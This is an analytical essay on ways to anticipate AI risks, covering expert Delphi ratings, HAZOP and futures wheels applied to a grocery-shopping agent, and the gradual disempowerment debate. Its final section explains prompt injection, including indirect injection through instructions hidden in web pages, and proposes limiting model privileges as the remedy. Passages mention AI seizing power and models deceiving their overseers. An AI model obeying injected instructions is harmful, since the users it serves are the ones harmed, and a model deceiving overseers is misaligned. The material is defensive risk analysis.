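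The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. In later rounds, they saw the distribution of the group's answers and other experts' anonymous reasons, and could revise their own ratings.

A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts considered two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average estimates for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

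| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

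Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

The order of the top five categories means little because their average severity ranges only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale and the confidence intervals overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could belong in either of the first two categories, so concern about that one risk may have raised both estimates.

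The definition of catastrophe makes the percentages look more alarming than they are. Losing $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, as does losing a million lives, though the financial loss is much less extreme. In earlier forecasting tournaments, where catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The scale also has no level for a loss of $50 billion, because "severe" financial loss ends at $10 billion.

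The comparison between scenarios is also rough. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of mitigations short to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The figure for competitive dynamics fell by ten percentage points, perhaps because the experts think this risk is easier to control, or because the figure started high enough to fall that far.

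The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, notes that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is a good reason to take the results seriously. But the paper describes the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, so they can't be compared with a safety threshold as directly as a dam's failure rate can.

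### What the fixed list left out

The study used the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. This let the experts compare risks on a common scale, but the study could only rank known categories, not discover new ones. If one of the experts had been the first person to notice chatbot-related delusions, she could have raised her estimate for overreliance or for false information, but the published average would not have shown why.

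Experts need a severity scale that fits each risk they rate. The list included AI welfare, but none of the scale's ten areas of harm covered harm to AI systems. Experts were told to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which several found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the AI welfare results out of their main figures and warned against reading the low ratings as a judgement that the subject is unimportant.

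The scoring probably put slow harms at a similar disadvantage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have found the severity thresholds easier to imagine for security failures than for gradual social change. In a separate question, all 272 experts saw the whole list and chose the three risks that worried them most. Overreliance ranked eighth on that question but twentieth for severity. The severity scale may have missed something about overreliance. But only experts with relevant expertise rated its severity, so the gap could also mean that people worry more about overreliance when it is outside their own field.

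The written comments are the best place to look for what the list missed. One expert objected that the study's list of actors had no place for somebody who is refused a loan because of a biased system. The category "affected stakeholder" seems to cover that person, so this gap may not be real, but someone scanning for new risks would still want to check such objections. The data are public, so anyone could do this.

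A future study could keep its fixed list and add one open question to the first round: "What harm have you seen or thought of that none of these descriptions fits?" The organisers could merge duplicates and have everyone score the answers in the second round. This would take little extra work and would combine the conservation scan's open submissions with the reach of a large Delphi study.

### Shared blind spots

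Wintle and colleagues recommend panels of people who think differently from one another, and suggest demographic diversity as a practical proxy. They note that scholars tend to be over-represented when researchers run a scan, and that language barriers keep others out. An open call for issues can help because it lets people contribute observations without joining the panel.

The MIT study covered 37 countries, but 79% of the experts who gave a region came from Europe or North America. Two came from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. Only nine worked for companies developing the most advanced AI. Some of the experts nominated themselves and may be more worried about AI than their colleagues. The conservation scan has a similar geographic limitation, as its organisers report only that more than 10% of its 700 contacts came from outside Europe, North America, Australia, New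 Zealand and Japan.

Adding more people of the same kind helps surprisingly little. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of r, and the experts are otherwise equally reliable, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 26 is worth about 3.1 independent experts and a panel of 272 about 3.3. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI risks, but people who read the same papers and attend the same conferences probably share many errors. Five nurses, teachers or call-centre workers could therefore add more to a panel of AI researchers than another hundred AI researchers.

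There is already evidence that AI experts share the error of underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong track records, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially too conservative. Benchmarks are standard tests, and a model can do well on them without being equally good at ordinary work, so the size of the error in practice is uncertain. But a panel that expects slow progress will tend to give low scores to any risk that depends on a capability it thinks is years away.

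Experts may, however, overestimate harm. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. An expert can underestimate how soon AI will be able to do something and still overestimate the damage it will then cause. There are therefore reasons to think the MIT estimates are too low and reasons to think they are too high, with no good way to tell which error is larger.

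Organisers can limit the effect of wrong timing estimates by asking about severity and timing separately. Panellists first score how bad a risk would be if AI systems had the necessary capability, then estimate when AI systems will have it. If the capability arrives early, the organisers can move the risk up the list without reconvening the panel. They should also publish the full range of dates, because the median alone doesn't show that some experts expected faster progress.

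### Using language models to generate and screen issues

Software has helped gather signals for years. Wintle and colleagues describe a biosecurity system that the Australian government has used since 2006. It collects articles from the internet, and registered users promote the relevant ones and reject the rest. It once picked up a report of oyster herpes on a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected French farm. In response, Australia required all used aquaculture equipment to be decontaminated on arrival.

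This is good evidence for automated gathering with human screening, but the system searched for words such as "disease" and "outbreak", so its designers already knew what kind of thing to look for. Wintle and colleagues considered this dependence on keywords a major limitation and doubted that computers would ever understand language better than people. That doubt now looks dated. Language models can find both the nurse's post about a late toddler and the father's cheerful app review, even though the two share no keywords, which should make them much more useful than keyword searches for collecting signals.

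The evidence that models can propose good new issues is weaker. Neither the conservation scan nor the MIT study compared human suggestions with a model's, because the scan's issues came from participants' research and contacts and the study's came from the repository. Foresight practitioners expressed doubts in the World Economic Forum's survey, but these are opinions, not test results.

Anonymous scoring makes it easy to test whether a model can suggest good issues. The organisers could add 20 issues written by a model to 80 from people, edit them all into the same style, and count how many of each reach the final list. They should also check whether somebody has already published any of the model's issues that reach the list, since a panel may mistake an unfamiliar idea for a new one. Even a model that produced only two good issues out of 20 would be worth using, because the panel could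 score the other 18 in a few minutes.

Screening is riskier, because no one can correct the mistake if a model wrongly discards an issue. Saeri and colleagues used language models to help summarise the experts' comments between rounds, but they checked the output and showed participants the original comments. A scan could similarly let a model merge duplicates and flag issues that look old, while people make the final decision on each removal. The Australian system keeps its rejected articles in a database to improve the software. Organisers who keep rejected issues can reread a random sample to find out what their screening tends to miss.

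## Reasoning forward to risks that have not yet caused an incident

A panel can score an issue only after somebody has proposed it, and people may not think of the harms a product could cause while few people use it. Chemical engineers have the same problem with a plant that hasn't been built. They can't wait for an explosion to reveal the hazards, so they go through the design and ask how each part might fail. Foresight practitioners take a change that seems likely and ask what would follow from it.

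Both approaches need adapting for AI, because a general-purpose model has no single task for an engineer to analyse. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that the international standard IEC 31010 helps organisations choose among such techniques, but they find that existing AI risk standards mainly address narrow systems, which do one kind of task.

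### Guidewords, what-if questions, fishbones and wheels

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team looks for ways a plant could depart from what its designers intended. The team divides the plant into parts and writes down what each should do, such as "this pump delivers 50 litres a minute". It then applies a fixed list of guidewords to each part, usually including "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "other than", "early" and "late". "Reverse", for example, prompts the team to consider liquid flowing backwards, which might never come up in an ordinary discussion. For every deviation that could occur, the team records the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards.

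HAZOP fails when nobody can state the intention precisely. The guide word "more" is clear when applied to a flow of 50 litres a minute, but means very little when applied to helping the user. The method therefore suits the online pharmacy's assistant, which has a defined job, better than the general-purpose model inside it.

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is quicker, often taking an afternoon, because the team looks at the whole system at once. A facilitator works through a list of prompts, such as wrong user, missing information and deliberate misuse, and the participants turn each one into a question, such as "What if a child uses her father's account?" or "What if the pharmacy's drug database is a month out of date?" The answers show how the system would cope with circumstances its designers did not plan for. The results depend heavily on who takes part, and a general-purpose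 model has more uses than any group can list. Ziosi and colleagues consider the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, particularly because a model's capabilities depend on its prompts, connected tools and surrounding software.

A fishbone diagram works backwards from a harm to its possible causes. The team writes the harm at the head of the fish, for example "a feverish child sees a doctor a day late", draws a bone for each family of causes, such as people, equipment and procedures, and keeps asking why. It might find that the AI assistant was too reassuring, perhaps because its supplier rewards high customer ratings, and that the surgery's phone line was closed when the parent was most worried. This is a good way to find causes outside the software, but somebody has to name the harm first. The diagram can also make causes look independent when they reinforce each other. In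 chatbot-related delusions, for example, a flattering chatbot may keep a user awake, and lack of sleep may make her more receptive to flattery.

A futures wheel starts from a change, so it doesn't need a known harm. The team writes the change in the middle of a page, puts its direct consequences in a ring around it, and then works out the consequences of those. The main difficulty is that the branches become more numerous and less certain with each ring. With five consequences at every point, the third ring has 125 entries. If each link has a 60% chance of holding, a three-link chain holds about 22% of the time (0.6³). With general-purpose AI, the change in the middle may also be out of date before the team finishes, because a new model can do things the old one couldn't.

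### A shopping agent under three guidewords

Some AI agents can now buy goods for consumers. A HAZOP team might write down the intention of one that buys a family's groceries as "When the household is about to run out of something, buy the same thing, within the budget, so that it arrives in time."

| Guideword | Deviation | Candidate risk |
|---|---|---|
| More | More agents than usual buy the same thing at once | After a rumour of a shortage, thousands of agents order extra infant formula on the same morning, and parents who shop in person find none |
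| Other than | The agent buys something other than the usual product | The agent replaces a sold-out formula for babies with a milk allergy with a cheaper one that contains cow's milk |
| Late | Information reaches the family late | The manufacturer sends a recall notice to the agent, which files it with the receipts |

The team found the risk of a late recall notice by applying the guideword "late" to information as well as goods. Applied to goods, "late" most obviously means that the formula arrives after the tin is empty, a problem online shops have always had. Chemical engineers similarly ask about "more" pressure and "more" heat as well as "more" flow.

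### The same agent in a futures wheel

The team writes "most households leave routine shopping to an agent" in the middle of the wheel. Each row of the table follows one branch outwards.

| First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|
| People stop looking at prices | They no longer know what nappies or milk should cost | Prices rise without complaint, and boycotts become hard to organise |
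| Shops redesign their websites for agents | They close the pages and phone lines that only people use | People without an agent struggle to buy basic goods |
| People see fewer advertisements | Sellers stop paying to reach them | Local newspapers that live on advertising close |
| Agents order exactly what each household needs | Shops hold less stock | A rumour of a shortage empties the shelves within hours |

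Only the empty shelves appear in both tables. The wheel did not produce the wrong formula or the unread recall, because its starting point is that agents work well enough for most households to use them. The guidewords only generate deviations from what designers intended, so they did not produce the loss of price knowledge, the excluded shoppers or the closed newspapers, where each agent does exactly what its designers intended.

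A company that sells such an agent should probably begin with the guidewords, since it can soon test for a bad substitution and fix it. The wheel is more useful to a consumer regulator. Both methods produce candidate risks with little effort, so a long list is not evidence that a product is dangerous.

### The OECD's sequence

*Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* (Polchar, 2024), a working paper for the OECD, includes the futures wheel as one step in a longer process for governments. The process begins with horizon scanning, which can draw on patents, crowd forecasts and generative AI as well as the usual sources. Futures wheels then trace the possible consequences of the signals, cross-impact analysis examines how developments affect one another, and scenarios called "Risk-Worlds" show how the risks might appear and interact in different futures.

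Cross-impact analysis can expose estimates that contradict each other. Suppose a panel gives a 40% chance that most households will use shopping agents by 2032, and a 30% chance that large retailers will close their websites to people by then. It also gives the closures a 90% chance if most households do use agents. These estimates are inconsistent because they imply a 36% chance of both happening (0.4 × 0.9), which is more than the 30% chance of closures overall. If the panel lowers the 90% to 60%, the chance of both falls to 24%. This leaves a 6% chance that closures happen without most households using agents, which means a 10% chance of closures if most households don't use them (0.06 ÷ 0.6). The panel can then discuss whether 10% is plausible.

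A Risk-World would place the same worry in different settings. For example, losing track of prices might do little harm in a country with 300 competing grocers but a lot of harm in a country with only three.

The process is demanding. Comparing 20 developments in both directions takes 380 judgements (20 × 19), and one unexpected advance in general-purpose AI could change many of them at once. OODA Loop's *Strategic foresight and scenario planning for emerging critical risks*, a summary of the OECD method, also lists the subjective ranking of signals and the cost of training people as difficulties.

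### Starting from what a system can do

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely and how severe chains of failures would be, often from the failure rates of components. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that relying on component failure rates doesn't carry over to modern AI, because nobody can split a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

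Their adaptation starts from three aspects of a system:

- capabilities: what it can do;
- domain knowledge: what it knows about particular subjects;
- affordances: what its surroundings allow it to do, such as spend money or send messages.

Assessors use these aspects to search for hazards, then trace the causal paths from those hazards to societal harm. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because they rarely have enough data for an exact figure. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

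The shopping agent can compare thousands of offers a minute (capability), draw on the rules for returns (domain knowledge) and pay with the family's card (affordance). Together, these would let it order the same coat from 30 shops and return 29. If many agents did so, small shops could go out of business. A team using the guideword "more" might have reached the same idea, but only if somebody had thought of returns.

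This approach suits general-purpose AI better than HAZOP because assessors don't need to state what the system is for. But they can list only the capabilities they know about, and the system's affordances change whenever a user connects a new tool. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can guarantee safety, and they recommend leaving a margin in the estimates for unforeseen risks.

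### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The wheel's first branch ended with consumers no longer able to organise a boycott, though no agent had malfunctioned. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues made a much larger argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that people could lose their influence through ordinary, incremental adoption of AI, without any attack or single failure. Researchers who worried about losing control of AI had mostly imagined AI systems seizing power abruptly. Kulveit and colleagues presented a version of the paper at a leading machine-learning conference that year as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

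The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human labour and thought. A state that depends on its workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated.
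3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, the systems need people less. Deliberate steering also weakens, since a strike has no force if the employer doesn't need the strikers.
4. The three systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can spread to the others.
5. If the losses go far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

The fourth step explains why a remedy in one system might not be enough. When companies replace staff with AI, the government collects less tax on wages and depends more on the companies that run the AI. Those companies then have more say over the rules on automation. Meanwhile, AI produces more of what people read and watch, and may make handing decisions to it seem normal, so voters ask for fewer limits.

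In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) suggest an earlier stage, in which people working with AI assistants outcompete people working alone. If the assistants distort what these teams value, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) adds that governments rush to help when an industry visibly collapses but neglect the slow decline in people's economic role. Sahoo is imagining the decades to 2049, so the paper describes a mechanism but gives no evidence that it will operate.

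### Why lists of events leave it out

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk without a single agent or defining event. Yet its flowchart has a box labelled "event" for AI displacing human labour, a process that would probably take years. Incident databases also have difficulty representing gradual processes, since their editors look for specific events.

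The MIT taxonomy's subdomain "loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and lose the ability to shape their lives. That definition fits the result, but a tester reading it would probably look for individuals who depend too much on a chatbot. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, one expert wrote that gradual disempowerment creates systemic failures that cheap controls seldom address. Yet the same expert estimated that such controls would halve the chance of catastrophe, from 10% under business as usual to 5%, which seems inconsistent with that comment.

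*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats gradual disempowerment as close to loss of control, although Kulveit and colleagues do not explicitly frame it that way. This classification affects the remedy, because safety teams concerned with loss of control often look for a model that deceives its overseers, and gradual disempowerment can happen without one.

### Would ownership, law and voting protect people?

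The most detailed economic objection comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies, land and machines. All income would go to these human owners if AI systems earned nothing. If AI systems earned wages, competition between cheap copies could push those wages down to running costs, and governments could tax anything left over. The likely result is extreme inequality among people rather than a loss of power by all of them.

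Defenders of the argument reply that property and benefits depend on a state to enforce them. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may have no way to replace it. People who no longer work would therefore rely on the state more, while the state would need them less. This is a good reply about ordinary citizens, but it does little to show how the owners of the largest AI companies would lose power. The request in the notes for a concrete account of that is justified.

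The disagreement about law and voting is similar. Officials in Britain collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides how much anyone pays, so formal authority can outlast real influence. But British kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious at the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) uses a stricter test, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Showing that people depend on AI is not enough to establish either condition.

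Much of the dispute is about what it means for AI to be aligned. According to the notes, well-aligned AI advisers would warn leaders that they were losing control, and handing decisions to such systems could even be an improvement. But a ministry's AI might be aligned with the ministry's own goals rather than with the minister or the public. It could then serve the institution faithfully while the people in it only signed off on its decisions. Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that giving every citizen a loyal AI representative would help a little but would not solve the problem, because states and corporations also pursue goals of their own.

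In a set of notes, one writer guesses that a scenario in which everyone is disempowered despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The writer then tried to make the strongest case for the scenario, imagining about 20 competing AI companies and a public that preferred not to hear warnings, and found it more convincing than expected.

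Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who feared losing their influence would organise, and the conflict could slow, divert or reverse the process. This omission is serious because workers and voters rarely accept large losses quietly. Organised resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it can fail, and Jedlička uses historical parallels mainly to illustrate possibilities. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* instead questions the first premise, about how well present institutions serve people. If they serve people less well than Kulveit and colleagues assume, the feedback meant to correct mistakes may already be weak.

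The slow pace is also reassuring, because people could study the problem as it developed and respond with better tools than they have now. But they would have to notice it while they still had influence, and the argument is hard to test. Sceptics would count continued elections as evidence against it, while believers would say elections had become a formality, so only a measure of people's real influence could settle the matter.

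### Measuring influence

Figures for AI use are a poor measure of whether people are losing power. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, programmers who use AI to write all their code may have gained power or lost it. For the same reason, *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard on AI's role in the economy, culture and society, is a poor measure of human decline.

A decisive coalition is a group whose members can together settle a decision, and it is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

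A board that decides by majority shows how this works:

| Board | Minimal coalitions | Only people | Only AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people | 3 pairs | 3 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 10 groups of three | 1 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 10 groups of three | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, people can't decide anything without an AI system's vote, although they still hold two of the five seats. In Moon and Boudreaux's model, erosion ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be one human dictator, so gradual disempowerment can be distinguished from concentration of power only by who belongs to the coalition, not by the number of coalitions. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, addresses concentration of power directly by proposing a measure of how much power different organisations and groups have to shape AI.

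Counting votes also misses AI systems that choose which options reach the board, a way for people to lose influence that Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. Nor does it detect people who approve whatever they receive. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing human overseers with cases they should reject. The pharmacy could put ten plainly wrong prescription changes into its pharmacist's queue, block them from taking effect and count how many she approved. The test would not reveal whether she had noticed an error and kept quiet for fear of blame.

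For individuals, Sharma and colleagues do not count losing a skill as disempowerment unless it distorts the person's beliefs, values or actions. Someone who has satellite navigation but can no longer navigate by the stars is no worse off. In feedback that Claude users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but one possibility is that different users started sending feedback. Two of the researchers also worked on the January 2025 paper, so this is not fully independent support for it. A rise among individuals also wouldn't show that societies were losing control.

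*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) adds that a measure of power must distinguish steering an outcome from getting a good one by luck. Someone who receives a generous income from AI companies however she votes is well off but has no control over the outcome. Measuring income alone would therefore miss the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### From a plausible story to a candidate worth tracking

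Reasoning forward produces far more scenarios than anyone can follow. A scenario is worth tracking when someone can state a mechanism, an observable early sign and a condition that would refute it. The table applies these criteria to two results from the shopping example and one part of the gradual disempowerment argument.

| Candidate | Mechanism | Early sign | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
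| Unread recalls | Agents receive safety notices and treat them as receipts | Agents fail to pass on test notices | Nearly all agents pass them on the same day |
| Lost price knowledge | People who never see prices cannot object to them | Agent users guess prices badly and pay more than similar shoppers | They guess badly but pay no more, because their agents switch sellers |
| States that neglect citizens | Governments serve people less when they need less tax from wages | As the share of tax from wages falls, policy follows public opinion less closely | The share falls steeply in several countries for ten years and policy follows opinion as closely as before |

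The first candidate could be tested in a week and the second in a year or two. The third would take much longer, and refuting it would not refute the arguments about culture and the economy. Scanners can start with countries that already get much of their revenue from oil, since their governments also depend less on taxing wages. Norway has large oil revenues and a government that still answers to its voters, which counts against a simple version of the mechanism. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, so scanners should look hardest at countries where AI revenue might arrive before strong institutions do.

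## Deciding whether a candidate needs a new category

Even when a candidate's mechanism is clear, few people will test for it or count it until it has a place on a list. An existing category will often do, as long as it leads readers to the right cause, the right remedy and the people who can apply it.

### Writing the candidate as a chain

Anyone classifying a candidate risk should first write it as a chain of hazard, event and consequence, because a label such as "overreliance" can hide a missing step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Ze Shen Chin, does this for six risks. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The chain is more useful for classification if it also includes who is harmed and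 a possible remedy.

For the parent who stopped ringing the doctor, the chain might be:

- **Source:** the pharmacy's supplier rewards high customer ratings, so its assistant is always reassuring.
- **Event:** a parent who would have rung the doctor does not.
- **Consequence:** a feverish child sees a doctor a day late.
- **People harmed:** the child, who never used the assistant.
- **Possible remedy:** the supplier changes what it rewards, and the assistant always lists the symptoms that need a doctor.

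If the classifiers can't fill in a link, they know what evidence to look for next.

They then try to code the candidate using the written definitions. The closest entry in the MIT taxonomy is overreliance, whose definition mentions inappropriate use of AI in a medical emergency. They check whether this category implies the same cause, remedy and responsible party as the candidate. The cause matches in part, because the parent trusted the assistant. The remedy does not match, because a warning against trusting AI would mean little to someone who has had only correct answers. The responsible party does not match either, because the category focuses on careless users, while the supplier is the one who can change the rewards.

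Coders should base their answers to these questions on the chain, not on the original report's wording. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as worded in its source document, to avoid imposing their own interpretation. They acknowledge that if a sentence about bias begins "the model generates", this rule makes the AI system the cause, even if the writer meant to blame developers. The rule is reasonable for summarising a literature, but it is a poor way to work out who should act.

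### Five possible outcomes

The table gives a rule for each outcome, with candidates from the pharmacy and shopping examples.

| Outcome | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| File it | Cause, remedy and responsible party all match | A shopping agent files a recall notice with the receipts. This is a lack of capability, and its developer can fix it |
| Widen a category | All three match, but the definition is too narrow | Shoppers lose track of prices. "Loss of human agency" covers key decisions, and buying milk is a small one |
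| Split a category | Some entries need one remedy and some another | Overreliance could separate users who trust too much from products that encourage it |
| Create a category | No entry leads to the right remedy, and the chain is complete | Thousands of agents buy up infant formula, and the list has no entry for interacting agents |
| Hold it in the residual category | A link in the chain is missing | Governments may neglect citizens whose taxes they no longer need, but nobody has observed it yet |

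Classifiers should first try filing the candidate under an existing category, then widening a category, then splitting one, and then creating a new one, because each option usually takes more work than the one before. Filing leaves the taxonomy unchanged, while widening changes a definition that other people have already used. Splitting means recoding every entry in the old category, and a new category needs tests, reporting rules and somebody to maintain it.

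A held candidate should have a review date, so that it isn't forgotten, and a note of what evidence would show whether it needs a new category. For the last example, the evidence might be a comparison of countries where the share of tax revenue that comes from wages has fallen, with a review in two years.

### How the MIT team changed its categories

The MIT repository's Domain Taxonomy is a precedent for adding categories. Slattery and colleagues built it by best-fit framework synthesis, revising an existing list until it covered the risks they had collected. They published the successive versions, so readers can see how the list grew.

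| Stage | Risks coded | Subcategories | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy | None | 20 | Starting point |
| First round | 100 | 24 | A seventh area for technical failures, and entries for security weaknesses, competitive pressure and governance failure |
| Second round | 100 more | 22 | Autonomous weapons lose their own entry, and labels no longer assume a language model |
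| Third round | 577 more | 23 | One entry splits into AI that pursues its own goals and AI with dangerous capabilities |

The second round is the most instructive because the list got shorter. Autonomous weapons had their own category for one round, then moved into a broader category for weapons and cyberattacks. The researcher who coded the risks also rechecked the first 100 against the revised list. Any team that changes a category should do this, or its figures will depend on when each item was coded.

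The split in the third round separated how a system behaves from what it can do. These need different tests, but the split also meant that an AI system that helps somebody build a biological weapon could fit in either category. The same overlap later caused problems in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues.

Slattery and colleagues warn that the starting framework acts as a "lens" on everything coded afterwards. They started from Weidinger's taxonomy, which was about language models, and in 2022 those mostly answered one person at a time. That may be why three rounds of coding produced no entry for groups of agents.

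The team also could not code some risks at all. Of the 1,612 in the 2025 edition, 135 lacked the information needed to identify a cause, and 87 did not meet the team's definition of a risk. A scanner can safely drop the 87. A new risk that has only been partly described would end up among the 135, so those entries deserve a review date.

### Testing the rules with two coders

Classification rules are useful only if different people apply them the same way. Suppose two coders separately judge whether each of 100 candidates fits an existing category.

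| | Second coder: fits | Second coder: does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: fits** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **First coder: does not fit** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 70 candidates, which sounds respectable. But two people who guessed at random, at the same rates, would both say "fits" 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and both say "does not fit" 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5). Chance agreement is therefore 0.5. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how much of the remaining agreement the coders achieved:

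κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. With only 100 candidates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.58, so a second trial could easily give a much higher or lower kappa. Still, the classification of 30 candidates depended on who coded them. At this level of agreement, if a team relies on one person's judgement to create categories, its list will partly reflect that person's habits.

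The pattern of disagreement helps to explain a low kappa. Here the first coder said "fits" in 20 of the 30 disputed cases, so she may read definitions more generously than the second. This is only a hint, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten if disagreements were equally likely in both directions. If the disputes are mostly about one category, its definition is probably vague. If the coders disagree about what happened, the chain is incomplete and rewriting the definition won't help.

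Sometimes the fault is just a confusing label. When Slattery and colleagues first tested their Causal Taxonomy, coders could mix up "unclear" and "unintentional", so the team changed "unclear" to "ambiguous". After a revision like this, the coders should test the new rules on new candidates, because they will remember their decisions on the old ones.

Percent agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If each coder says "fits" for 95 of 100 candidates and they agree on 92, chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is only 0.16. The MIT team reported that two screeners agreed on 21 of 23 articles (91%) when deciding what to include in the review. Most articles in a large search are irrelevant, so two people who rejected nearly everything would agree about as often. A single reviewer coded the risks, and the team reported no agreement figure for that step.

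A high kappa doesn't prove that the coders are right either, because two people with the same training might both file the reassured parent under false information every time.

### Prompt injection and the wrong remedy

In September 2022, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" for a trick people were using against applications built on language models. A developer would write an instruction, such as "translate this into French", and attach whatever the user typed. If the user typed a different instruction, the model often followed the user's instruction instead.

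Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, a database attack that was then more than 20 years old. In both attacks, a system treats data as an instruction. Websites often build database commands that include text a visitor has typed into a form. If that text contains part of a command, the database may execute it, letting the attacker read or change everything stored there.

At that stage, the attacker was usually the user, and the victim was usually the company whose application misbehaved. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not What You've Signed Up For* that the attacker doesn't have to use the application. They hid instructions in material that a model would later read, such as a web page, and the model followed them while serving someone else. This is indirect prompt injection, and the drug manufacturer's leaflet in the pharmacy example works the same way. Indirect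 injection changes a link in the chain because the user is now among the people harmed.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested in 2023 that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison had become dangerous, and reported that many security professionals assumed the two were alike and so misunderstood prompt injection.

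The argument for separating prompt injection from SQL injection is that they need different remedies. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model receives instructions and data together, as a single stream of text from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can train it to give priority to their instructions, or mark which passages are data, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed. Someone who puts both problems in the same category will look for a complete fix for prompt injection, which may never exist.

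David C prefers to compare it to a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on his behalf. This leads to a different remedy, which is to limit what the model can do, on the assumption that somebody will eventually trick it. One simple rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading material from some party should have only that party's privileges. The pharmacy's assistant could then still read the leaflet but could not change an order while doing so, because the manufacturer has no right to change orders.

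Even this category doesn't fit perfectly, because programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises against using them where a system could not tolerate the remaining risk. That conclusion depends on how current models work, and David C says only that a complete fix may never come. A future design that kept instructions and data apart would make the database comparison much more accurate, but developers who connect assistants to email and payments today can't wait for one.

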